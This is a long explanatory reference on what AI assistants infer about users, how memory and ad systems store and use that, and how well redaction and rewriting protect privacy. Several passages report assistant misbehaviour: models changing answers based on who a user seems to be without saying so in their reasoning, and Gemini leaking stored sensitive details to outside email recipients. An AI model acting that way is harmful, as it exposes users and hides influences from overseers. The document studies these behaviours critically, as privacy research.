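The researchers then compared the activations in each pair. The more the cue changed the activations, the more it usually changed the films, with a correlation of up to .87. In groups where the films hardly changed, the correlation was weak or absent.

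They also ran the removal test that the second objection to probes calls for. They averaged the difference that a cue makes to the activations, which gives a direction, and subtracted that part while the model was answering:

new activations = old activations − α × (part that lies along the cue's direction)

In Qwen3-8B, with α set to 5, this lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues, or about two fewer such films in every three lists of five. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics worked less well, and with another model it sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way.

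This is good evidence that the model was using the information, but the largest reductions overstate how much. An α of 1 removes the cue's contribution exactly, while an α of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as strong. The effect grew steadily with α, so the largest reductions came partly from pushing the model in the opposite direction.

A model might suggest films about Black families to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because it is continuing the topic, just as it might suggest films about boats to someone who mentions sailing. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first infer the user's race. The difference matters for privacy because a model that only continues a topic hasn't inferred anything about the user that it could apply elsewhere.

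### Implied jobs and personalities

A similar test for occupation would have to keep the topic fixed and change only the user's role. "I gave her 5 mg at ten" and "they gave me 5 mg at ten" are about the same drug, but the first user is more likely to be a nurse. If the model later answered a question about shoes differently for the two users, it would probably be using the role rather than the topic. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

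The closest evidence comes from *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models treat particular people. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet the names, email addresses and jobs or employers of 280 users through Claude Code, a programming tool that normally shows the model the user's email address. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. In one, Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way.

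With 70 well-known people in AI, that confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary users. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it was 5 points lower, almost eight times the usual variation between ordinary users. It was also lower with invented people who had the same employers, but by less, so an employer's name can have a small effect even when the model has no information about the person.

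Askell stood out among 280 people, so part of her result may be chance. But her name also lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models were given the name and workplace, so the study doesn't show that they would infer a job from conversation and react to it.

There is even less evidence on personality. None of the 13 attributes in the study by Holmov and colleagues is a Big Five trait. They include emotional state and style of interaction, but these describe how a user comes across at the moment and may soon change. When GPT-4 rated people's personalities after a short conversation with a plain assistant, its ratings correlated with their questionnaire scores at only about .12, so a model probably doesn't infer much more about personality when nobody asks it to. It might infer a little more, since the Llama decoder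 identified gender slightly more accurately than direct questions did.

### Inferences that the model puts into words

Users could notice and correct such inferences if models usually mentioned them, but Zhong and colleagues found few mentions in their main experiment. Another model searched 14,066 trials for reasoning that mentioned who the user was and found it in 118 of them (0.84%). The true share may be higher because only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning were available.

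In the comparison of models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The changes in behaviour persisted even in models that rarely mentioned the user, so someone reading a model's reasoning can miss most of what it infers about the user.

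When the researchers told models that the user worked in AI alignment, the models mentioned it much more often than they mentioned a recognised name. Turning reasoning off also reduced the effect on their behaviour much more. A stated job therefore seems to influence behaviour partly through explicit reasoning, while a recognised name mostly does so without it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) try to put such unstated inferences into words. They trained one copy of Claude to describe a list of activations in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more the description is rewarded. Nobody tells the first copy what to look for, but its descriptions sometimes include the user's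 gender or occupation when the context allows an inference.

These descriptions helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They then found training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. The model had apparently learned to infer a user's "real" native language from faint or spurious clues.

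The model made this inference unprompted, and it visibly changed the answer, although the model never said it thought the user was Russian. But the descriptions also contain false details, and the copy of the model that writes them may add its own conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur over several words and check them by other methods. A single mention of "nurse" in such a description would be weak evidence of what the model believed.

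It isn't clear how often assistants mention inferred traits in their visible answers to real users. Assistants did so in the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, but the users were language models. Researchers could search donated chat histories for phrases like "as a nurse" and check whether the user had already mentioned being one, as many probably have. An assistant can also save an inference in its notes, where it may affect much later conversations.

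### When adapting to the user helps

Much of this adaptation is competent help. A programmer who pastes an error log and asks about a deadlock doesn't want an explanation of what a thread is. A nurse who asks about a potassium level in the units used on the ward needs a precise answer, and advice to see a doctor would waste her time. Yan and colleagues point out that even age cues can be useful, because a child who asks for films should get ones suitable for children.

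The assistant mostly needs to judge what the user knows about the subject, and the question itself often shows that. It needn't conclude from medical vocabulary that the user is a nurse. People with a long illness learn the vocabulary too, and an assistant that mistakes a patient for a professional might leave out a warning the patient needs. When safety depends on the difference, the assistant can ask whether the question is about the user or somebody in their care. A user who answers knowingly discloses that information.

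The privacy problem begins when the inference goes beyond the question that justified it. Suppose the assistant concludes from the potassium question that the user is a nurse, guesses that she earns a modest salary, and a week later leaves the direct flights out of her holiday options. This does her the same harm whether the guess is right or wrong. She never mentioned her job or her income, and she can't correct a guess she doesn't know about.

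Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the personalization. The nurse would surely endorse the technical answer about potassium and object to the missing flights. This test is harder to apply when she likes the result but would not have wanted the assistant to keep the inference behind it.

Retaining information about a user can also reveal it to other people, even if they never see the assistant's records. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that someone can infer what an assistant has retained from the choices it makes, using follow-up questions to settle unclear cases. Weakening the influence of the retained information made this harder, but could also remove the personalization that users wanted.

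## What deployed assistants record about users, and what the records can be used for

When a chat ends, whatever the assistant inferred about the user normally goes with it. A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless software puts one in its prompt, and that is what memory features do. The assistant saves a short note, such as "User works night shifts", and the software adds it to the hidden instructions at the start of later chats. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of what can go wrong with memory, describes the simplest version, which many products use:

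prompt = all saved notes + the new question

The assistant's context includes all the notes, whether or not they are relevant to the request. A note about night shifts would be included even when the user asks for ideas for her brother's birthday, and it might affect the suggestions.

Saving a note also separates it from the evidence. Suppose a user asks how to space out her father's heart tablets, and the assistant saves "User is a nurse". In that chat, the message about her father still contradicts the guess. A month later, the model is given the note without that message, so there is little to indicate that the guess is wrong. The assistant may mention her nursing, and if she doesn't correct it, the next note may add a ward or a specialism, much as the notes grew in the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues.

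### 2,050 notes from 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the notes that ChatGPT had saved about real users. These users had exercised their right under European law to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, then donated it to a collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026).

Dash and colleagues studied 80 of these donors, all recruited through Prolific. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men. ChatGPT saved its notes with an internal tool called "bio", and the exported data include each use of the tool. The researchers found 2,050 notes about 65 people, or about 32 each, and none for the other 15. The notes came from 1,058 conversations, in which roughly one message in eleven led to a note.

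The study's main figures are all percentages of notes, but the researchers arrived at them in quite different ways.

| Result | What the researchers counted | Agreement with human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 96% saved without a request | Notes whose triggering message had no phrase like "remember" or "add to memory" | Not reported |
| 28% with personal data, 7% with specially protected data | GPT-4o's labels, based on definitions in European law | 74% (the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time) |
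| 52% with psychological content | GPT-4o's labels, using seven kinds of mental state | 93% (the humans agreed with each other 96% of the time) |
| 84% grounded in what users said | Words in the note that also appear in the user's history | Not applicable |

Only 84 notes followed a message with one of the search phrases. The search would miss requests worded differently, such as "from now on, assume I'm vegetarian". The paper also lists only English phrases, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got nearly the same result when they searched the same donated histories as Zaman and Garimella in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. Over 95% of the notes followed no detected request.

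The notes ChatGPT saved without a request were not secret. OpenAI said on its help page in January 2026 that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and the app showed a message when it saved one. Users could also read and delete the notes. A widely shared post on X in October 2026 still claimed that ChatGPT was secretly writing a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times UK pointed out in *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) that the study looked at stored notes from one small group, not profiles of every user.

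The figures for personal data are the least reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 English notes, and their labels matched GPT-4o's only 74% of the time on average. If they had found personal data about as often as GPT-4o did, a program that always answered "no" would have matched them about 82% of the time. The researchers also told GPT-4o to leave out facts that don't identify anyone, so the 28% is closer to the share of notes that contain an identifying detail. The share that the law would treat as personal data is probably much higher.

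The researchers found personal data in the notes about 91% of participants and specially protected data, such as health or religion, in the notes about 54%. The notes included health information for 35% of participants and details of "economic identity" for 62%. The latter category presumably covers many jobs, but the study reports no separate count of occupations.

The psychological content in 52% of the notes is less alarming than it sounds. Nearly three quarters of those notes, or about 38% of all notes, contain a "desire", a category that includes any preference or goal, so "User prefers short answers" could count. Emotions appear in about 7% of all notes. One real note records that a user "has been feeling lonely at times", and another that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was.

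None of the seven categories is a personality trait. Because most of the notes record what someone wants or plans to do, Dash and colleagues place them between passing moods and lasting traits. They suggest that an advertising platform needs to know only a user's broad interests, while an assistant that works with one person for months needs to know that person's goals. Someone could try to estimate Big Five scores from a list of goals and fears, but nobody did so in this study.

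### Most notes repeat what users said

The 84% matters most for attribute inference, because it is meant to show whether ChatGPT was recording what people had told it or guessing. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of notes that are directly grounded in users' own words. The methods section describes something weaker, an average over all notes of this ratio:

overlap = words of the note found in the user's text / all words of the note

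The overlap depends heavily on how much text the researchers searched. It was 47% for the message that triggered the note, 63% when they added the user's earlier messages in the conversation, and 70% when they also added earlier notes from that conversation. It reached 84% only when they included all the user's past conversations and notes. Some of that rise is due to chance, because a long history contains most common words. For example, a user who mentions her father's night nurse in one conversation and her own work in another has supplied most of the words in "User works as a night nurse", even if she is not a nurse herself.

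In a better test, Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o each note together with the user's history and asked how well the history supported the note.

| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated 50 notes and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. So most notes record what users disclosed about themselves. The rest are about 290 inferences and 185 poorly supported notes, or roughly four inferences and three poorly supported notes for each person who had any notes. Some of the poorly supported notes were probably correct. When a user uploaded a CV and asked for a cover letter, ChatGPT could read the name in the file, but GPT-4o couldn't see the file and judged the note unsupported. But the history included earlier notes, so a wrong note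 could make a later one look well supported.

The inferences in the paper's examples are small. One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet. Another asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana". This is probably true, but the user may have wanted music for a party or a teenage son.

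In one example, a user told ChatGPT to change a named person's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer, and ChatGPT saved a note that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The person appears to be a character the user was inventing. The note is accurate as long as it keeps the character's name, but a later summary that omits the name would make the job appear to be the user's. Llama made a similar mistake with the fictional cover letter in WildChat.

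A note can also repeat the user's words and still change their meaning. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's notes tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. In an invented example, "I've been so anxious about Thursday's interview" might become "User has anxiety". Anyone who later estimated the user's neuroticism from the notes would score it too high.

Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, as part of a tool that rewrites revealing questions before a user sends them. They trained the models on notes from only five people and judged around four fifths of the models' notes to be close to ChatGPT's. When the models wrote a note for every message, including those ChatGPT had skipped, the share with sensitive information rose from 28% to 32–35%. Anyone who holds the chats can therefore produce similar notes, so deleting the notes does little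 good if the chats remain.

### How memory works now

The notes in these studies come from a system that OpenAI has largely replaced. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved separate notes during conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, introduces a stronger version of that process as the main system. The new system combines many conversations into one description of the user and revises it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI presents it as an advantage that people no longer need to ask ChatGPT to remember anything.

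The change makes it harder to repeat the study by Dash and colleagues, who could match each old note to the message that triggered it. A description built from hundreds of chats has no single trigger, and it could combine facts into conclusions that no individual message supports. It is an open question whether the description contains more inferences than the old notes did, because both studies used data from before the change.

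Users also see less detail than in the old list, which showed each note in full. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the new summary may leave out details, and the list of sources below an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Users can go back to the old list where that option is available. In January 2026, this help page said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asked. The current version drops that sentence and says that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

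Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now saves short files on individual topics during chats, and that the user can read, edit or delete each file. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. If a user turns on saving for these subjects, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about one of them.

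Occupation isn't among the sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* puts the user's role, projects and professional context first in its list of what Claude remembers. The list also includes "working style", which is about as close to conscientiousness as any of the companies' descriptions come.

Gemini can draw on much more than chats. An older feature stores facts that users enter or ask it to remember, such as "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A newer feature lets Gemini use past chats, and Google extended it to free users outside Europe in February, 9to5Google (2026) reported. Gemini Live, the spoken version, gained the same kind of memory in June, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade* (2026).

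Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a further opt-in feature that lets Gemini also consult Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. *Building Personal Intelligence*, also from Google, explains that when a user asks about restaurants near a hotel, Gemini searches for the booking, the flight time and the places where the user has eaten before. Unlike a fixed list of notes, this feature lets the model collect evidence when a question comes up. A payslip in Gmail would show a user's occupation without any inference from chats. The feature is in beta, and Google doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

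Meta AI saves details about users when they ask it to or when it detects a relevant one, and then shows the words "Memory updated". Meta says the assistant also personalises its answers using the age and gender in a user's profile and interests based on their activity on Meta's other products.

| Assistant | How it learns about the user | Sensitive subjects | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
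| ChatGPT | Background process over past chats, plus files and connected apps on some plans | Can appear if the user mentions them | A summary that may omit details |
| Claude | Saves topics during chats | Off by default, and some, such as immigration status, never saved | Each saved topic |
| Gemini | Saved facts, past chats, and Google apps if the user opts in | Avoids "proactive assumptions" about subjects like health, but will discuss them if asked | Saved facts, past chats and, usually, the sources of an answer |
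| Meta AI | Saves details on request or automatically | Some need an explicit request | A list of saved details |

Google's policy on proactive assumptions, as quoted by 9to5Google, is the only one in the table about inferences. The others mainly concern what to store. An assistant could follow those policies and still infer from a user's shopping list that she is pregnant, then adjust its answers during that chat.

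### What the memory page leaves out

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) checked whether users can see everything that an assistant keeps about them. They invented two people with 83 possible attributes, such as age, health conditions and family relationships, and chose unusual details that an assistant couldn't guess by luck. In June and July 2026, a program posed as these people in chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then asked each assistant about them in new conversations.

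On average, the visible memory showed about 20% fewer attributes than the assistants had stored. Some of the gap may exist because most of these products can also search old chats, which a memory page doesn't list individually. But a user who relies on that page will underestimate how much information the assistant has about them.

The researchers then deleted everything they could. This removed most of the information, but all five assistants still revealed some of it, including details about health and self-harm. The study used only two invented users, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real people. Those users also stated their attributes in the chats, so the study doesn't show what happens to inferred attributes after deletion.

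OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that deleting information takes more than one step. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT doesn't delete a saved memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Claude's older summaries dropped information from deleted chats, but its new topic files keep it until the user deletes the topic as well. Choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT makes it bring the subject up less but doesn't delete the information.

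Other people's text can end up in the record too. Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with an ordinary task. Copilot stored 25% more attributes than in chats without such phrases, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. The documents in this test were about the invented user, but if a user pastes in a colleague's email with the line "remember I'm off for surgery on the 9th", the assistant could well save a note about surgery to that user's memory.

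Assistants can also disclose stored information to outsiders. When Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails, it disclosed stored details, some of them highly sensitive, to the outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. They tested only Gemini and describe the result as a demonstration that such leaks are possible.

### Advertising, age checks and work accounts

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see them.

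According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT matches ads to the current conversation. If a user has personalised ads turned on, it can also use past chats and memory. ChatGPT therefore chooses ads using information about the individual user, but advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. ChatGPT doesn't show ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics, and OpenAI has not initially offered personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

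OpenAI doesn't list occupation or personality among the things it uses to choose ads, and it may not need to estimate either. A system that matches ads to topics could show a nurse an ad for comfortable work shoes because she has asked about sore feet on long shifts, even if it never labels her a nurse. An advertiser that aims an ad at conversations about long shifts can also guess something about the people who click on it, although OpenAI never sends it their chats. OpenAI promises safeguards against very narrow targeting, which would limit what advertisers can guess.

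Meta goes further in one respect, because it uses conversations with its AI to choose what people see on its other products. This change took effect in most regions on 16 December 2025. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking. Meta may infer that this person is interested in hiking and show them hiking groups or ads for boots. When it chooses ads, Meta excludes conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The list does not include occupation or personality.

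Age is the clearest example of a personal attribute that a provider infers and acts on. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. The system may use the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, and the age of the account. Its estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. If the system estimates that an adult is probably under 18, ChatGPT limits some kinds of content until the user proves their age with a selfie or an identity document.

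OpenAI admits the predictions are imperfect but doesn't give an error rate on that page. Llama's poor results on age in the donated histories aren't a good guide to their accuracy, because those users were all adults, and school homework is a much stronger clue than anything that separates a 33-year-old from a 36-year-old. Users can at least see which age category they are in and correct it, and the inference has a visible effect, unlike most of an assistant's guesses about its users.

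An employer that provides Claude through a Team or Enterprise plan with memory turned on can obtain notes on how an employee works and what they are working on. Its administrators can't open or edit an employee's memories in the app, but Anthropic's help page says they can export all memory and conversations, including "incognito" chats, which don't appear in the employee's own history. The ability to export these notes doesn't show that any employer uses them to judge staff.

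### Persuasion fitted to personality

People who worry about personality inference often fear it will be used for persuasion. A company or campaign that knew someone was anxious could sell her an alarm system with a story about burglars, and sell the same system to her relaxed neighbour as a convenience.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) cites early studies, including two published by Matz and colleagues in 2024, in which people found personalised messages from language models more persuasive than generic ones. But a message people rate as persuasive doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for charitable donations. These variations affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their donations.

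The best-known experiment since then is by Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. As *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports, GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. These are almost certainly the same result in two forms, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%:

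1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = .644

The 81.2% figure also combines two differences, because it compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it. Measuring the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The information was demographic, so the experiment doesn't test personality.

Larger studies give less support to using personality profiles for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They found that further training and better prompts increased persuasiveness far more than a larger model did. *Sensed but Not Told* concludes from other large studies that tailoring a message to the recipient adds little to a strong generic prompt.

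An incorrect profile can also do harm. In two studies reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, language models wrote appeals for donations. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while appeals that fitted the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one.

This matters a great deal when the profile is a guess. Suppose an advertiser sends a special message to everyone a model places in the top third on a trait. Let the message gain g, compared with a generic one, among people who really are in the top third, lose h among people in the bottom third, and make no difference to the rest. Then:

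average gain = g × share really in the top third − h × share really in the bottom third

The shares follow from the correlation between the model's scores and people's true scores, using the result for normally distributed traits in the first part of this reference. The table gives the average gain as a percentage of g, the average gain from a perfect profile.

| Correlation | If a mismatch costs as much as a match gains | If it costs twice as much |
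|---|---|---|
| .12 (short chat with a plain assistant) | 9% | −20% |
| .30 (typical for social media posts) | 24% | 2% |
| .40 (close to a chatbot that secretly assesses the user) | 32% | 14% |

At a correlation of .12, tailoring would keep less than a tenth of the benefit of a perfect profile at best, and could easily backfire. Months of chats might allow better profiles, but even at .40 tailoring would lose two thirds of the benefit. When the benefit of a perfect profile is small or doubtful, inferred traits can't add much for any one person, though a tiny gain might still be worthwhile across millions of customers if mismatches don't do too much harm.

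These experiments tested only single messages and short debates. An assistant that has advised someone for a year has more chances to influence her, and she may trust it more than she trusts a stranger in a debate.

Such an assistant would also have more useful information than an estimated trait. Dash and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Somebody could use that note to sell the user an expensive training course, without needing a neuroticism score.

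## What users expect, and how well redaction, rewriting and refusal protect them

A user who wants to keep her job private first has to notice which of her messages point to it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 240 American adults through Prolific and showed each four short, artificial comments from a pool of 32. Each comment contained enough evidence for a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. They then learned the answer, said how much it concerned them, and tried to rewrite the comment to prevent the inference.

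On average, participants rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Answering at random would give 40%, since two of the five options counted as correct. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Daily chatbot users did no better than those who rarely used chatbots.

The occupation result comes from only four comments, and the official answer for at least one of them is debatable. Its writer mentions turning 30 and adds that "folks respected me driving them around more". The official answer is taxi driver, but the writer could also have been giving friends lifts. When occupation was the right answer, participants most often chose age, which is a reasonable reading of a comment about turning 30. So people probably underestimate how much they reveal about their jobs, but perhaps by less than the 21% suggests.

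After learning the answers, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% were not concerned about any. Concern hardly varied between attributes. But the comments described imaginary people, so the participants' own privacy was not at risk.

### Reactions to guesses about oneself

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Their tool extracted facts from each person's messages, drew further conclusions from those facts, and scored the conclusions for sensitivity. Each participant rated twelve conclusions, six they had picked themselves and six the tool chose for their high sensitivity scores. One rating was missing, which left 215.

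The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were much less comfortable with other companies using the inferences than with the AI platform using them. Of the six kinds of inference, they were most willing to share those about interests and least willing to share those about relationships.

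| Comfort out of 5 | AI platform, to improve chats | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Who receives an inference seems to matter more to people than how sensitive it is. Survey respondents were slightly more comfortable with the platform using a guess about their relationships than with advertisers using one about their interests. However, the survey paired each recipient with only one use, so respondents may have objected to targeted ads rather than to advertisers having the information.

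Participants were much more likely to be uncomfortable with an inference if they thought it was wrong. The reported percentages imply that they judged about 34 inferences to be wrong and were uncomfortable with 22 of these (65%), compared with 15 of the 166 they judged accurate (9%). The survey asked about comfort with an inference and comfort with its use separately, so we can't tell whether accuracy or destination matters more. But both appear to matter more than sensitivity, which only five participants gave as a reason why an accurate inference went too far. Twelve said that the inference came from outside what they mainly used ChatGPT for, and nine said that the system had no need to know it.

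People were less comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.74, than with those they found intrusive but unsurprising, which averaged 3.17.

Two of the tool's mistakes are typical of chat logs. One participant had pasted a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Participants generally felt that text they shared for a task shouldn't be used as evidence about who they are. Such a rule would exclude most evidence about users' occupations, which comes mainly from requests for help at work.

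Participants wanted to see which messages had led to an inference and to correct it if it was wrong. They also wanted to be able to keep an inference without letting others use it, to let it expire, and to approve each transfer to another company. A single opt-out switch offers none of these controls. But Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that approving every transfer would soon become tiresome.

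These results are tentative because the study had only 18 participants, most of them young and familiar with AI. All of them had agreed to run their chat history through a researcher's tool, which the most worried users would probably refuse to do. That tool made the inferences, so they may differ from what ChatGPT infers.

### Removing names and places

The simplest protection is to remove identifying details before anyone else gets the text. In their 2023 experiment, Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit profiles through a commercial redaction tool from Microsoft Azure. It masked names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and words for types of people, such as "husband", with asterisks. When GPT-4 tried to infer the attributes again, its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%.

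The table covers five attributes, including location and occupation, grouped by how hard the human labellers had found them.

| Hardness | Original text | Redacted text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 (often needed a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

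Redaction works best when the text states the attribute, and much less well when a reader has to infer it. Level 4 is an exception because those inferences often depended on one thing the labellers had to look up, such as a local event, and the tool could remove its name. The small drop at level 5 is weak evidence because it seems to come from one label out of 13.

Redaction leaves in a phrase like "hook turn" because it isn't a name. It can miss clues to a person's job for the same reason. In the invented message at the start of this reference, a redaction tool might remove "31", "Monday" and "parents" but leave the mention of marking lab reports.

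Wang and colleagues tested Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in a message to a chatbot and suggests replacements. It suggested changes to 78% of the comments. In those comments, placeholders such as "[NAME1]" blocked the inference 24% of the time, and vaguer wording blocked it 12% of the time. Rescriber's designers built it to catch explicit details, not to prevent inference. Removing whole messages from the donated histories didn't prevent inference either.

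### Rewriting the message

Rewriting a whole message can remove clues that redaction misses, but people aren't very good at it. The participants in *Beyond PII* blocked the inference in 28% of their rewrites, even though they knew which attribute to hide. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. If noticing a risk and removing it are independent, people would spot and hide only about 13% of these inferences on their own (.48 × .28).

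In the taxi driver example, one participant replaced the mention of driving with "when I gave them rides", which didn't prevent the inference, while ChatGPT's "when interacting with them" did. But a participant did better than ChatGPT on a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT wrote "a famous palace" and kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. The participant wrote about a local ghost story and an executed man, and the model could no longer name the city.

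Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see what worked. Paraphrasing, the most common strategy, succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general. Both figures are too high because the researchers chose a sample with about as many successes as failures. Weighting the sample to match the overall success rate of 28% gives roughly 18% for paraphrasing and 43% for generalising.

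Models can do much better if they check their own work. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, set two models against each other:

1. The first model reads the text and guesses the author's attributes, with reasons.
2. The second model reads those guesses and changes the parts of the text that led to them.
3. The first model tries again on the new version.
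4. The process stops when the first model can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

They tested this method, called adversarial anonymization, on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 to make the final guesses.

| Version of the text | Attributes GPT-4 guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Redacted by Azure | 66.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, three rounds | 45.3% |
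| Rewritten by GPT-4, five rounds | 41.6% |

GPT-4 left about ten points more after five rounds when it rewrote without the first model's guesses. The guesses probably help the rewriting model find clues it would otherwise overlook.

Random guesses about sex, which makes up about a quarter of the labels, would account for 13 points of the remaining 41.6%. Rewriting also hid precise facts better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after redaction. For country, the figures were 46.1% and 59.2%.

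Some correct guesses relied on stereotypes. GPT-4 still guessed that someone who had written about shades of lipstick was a woman after the rewriting had removed every direct reference to her sex. To block that guess, the rewriting model would have to remove any mention of lipstick, which was the point of the comment. This kind of protection therefore works best for people who don't fit the stereotype, though they may dislike the model's wrong assumptions about them.

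Nobody seems to have tested adversarial anonymization on the Big Five. It might work well for extraversion in introductions like those Harbison and Goel studied, since GPT-4o-mini lost most of its accuracy there once they masked the activities people listed. But a rewrite that changes someone's tone and interests would be hard to accept as their own words.

### What a rewrite costs in usefulness

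Staab and colleagues asked 50 people to judge comments that GPT-4 had rewritten or Azure had redacted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewrites scored .73 for keeping the original meaning, and the redactions scored .47. The rewrites scored .93 for being usable in an online conversation, and the redactions scored .37. The score for meaning fell with each round of rewriting, from .79 after the first to .67 after the third.

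Removing personal details from a question to an assistant is often harder than removing them from a Reddit comment meant to amuse people, because the answer may depend on them. Dash and colleagues designed their rewriting tool, Attribution Shield, for such questions. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis, so that the assistant has less reason to save a note about the user.

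Dash and colleagues report that over 94% of the rewritten questions prevented attribution to the user, but their test was much easier than this suggests. They gave GPT-4o about 36 pairs of original and rewritten questions and asked which attributed less to the user personally. GPT-4o chose the rewrite in 94.4% of pairs for one version of the tool and in all of them for another. They did not test whether a model could still infer anything about the user from the rewrites. Someone who asks for strategies for quitting cannabis, for example, probably uses it or lives with someone who does.

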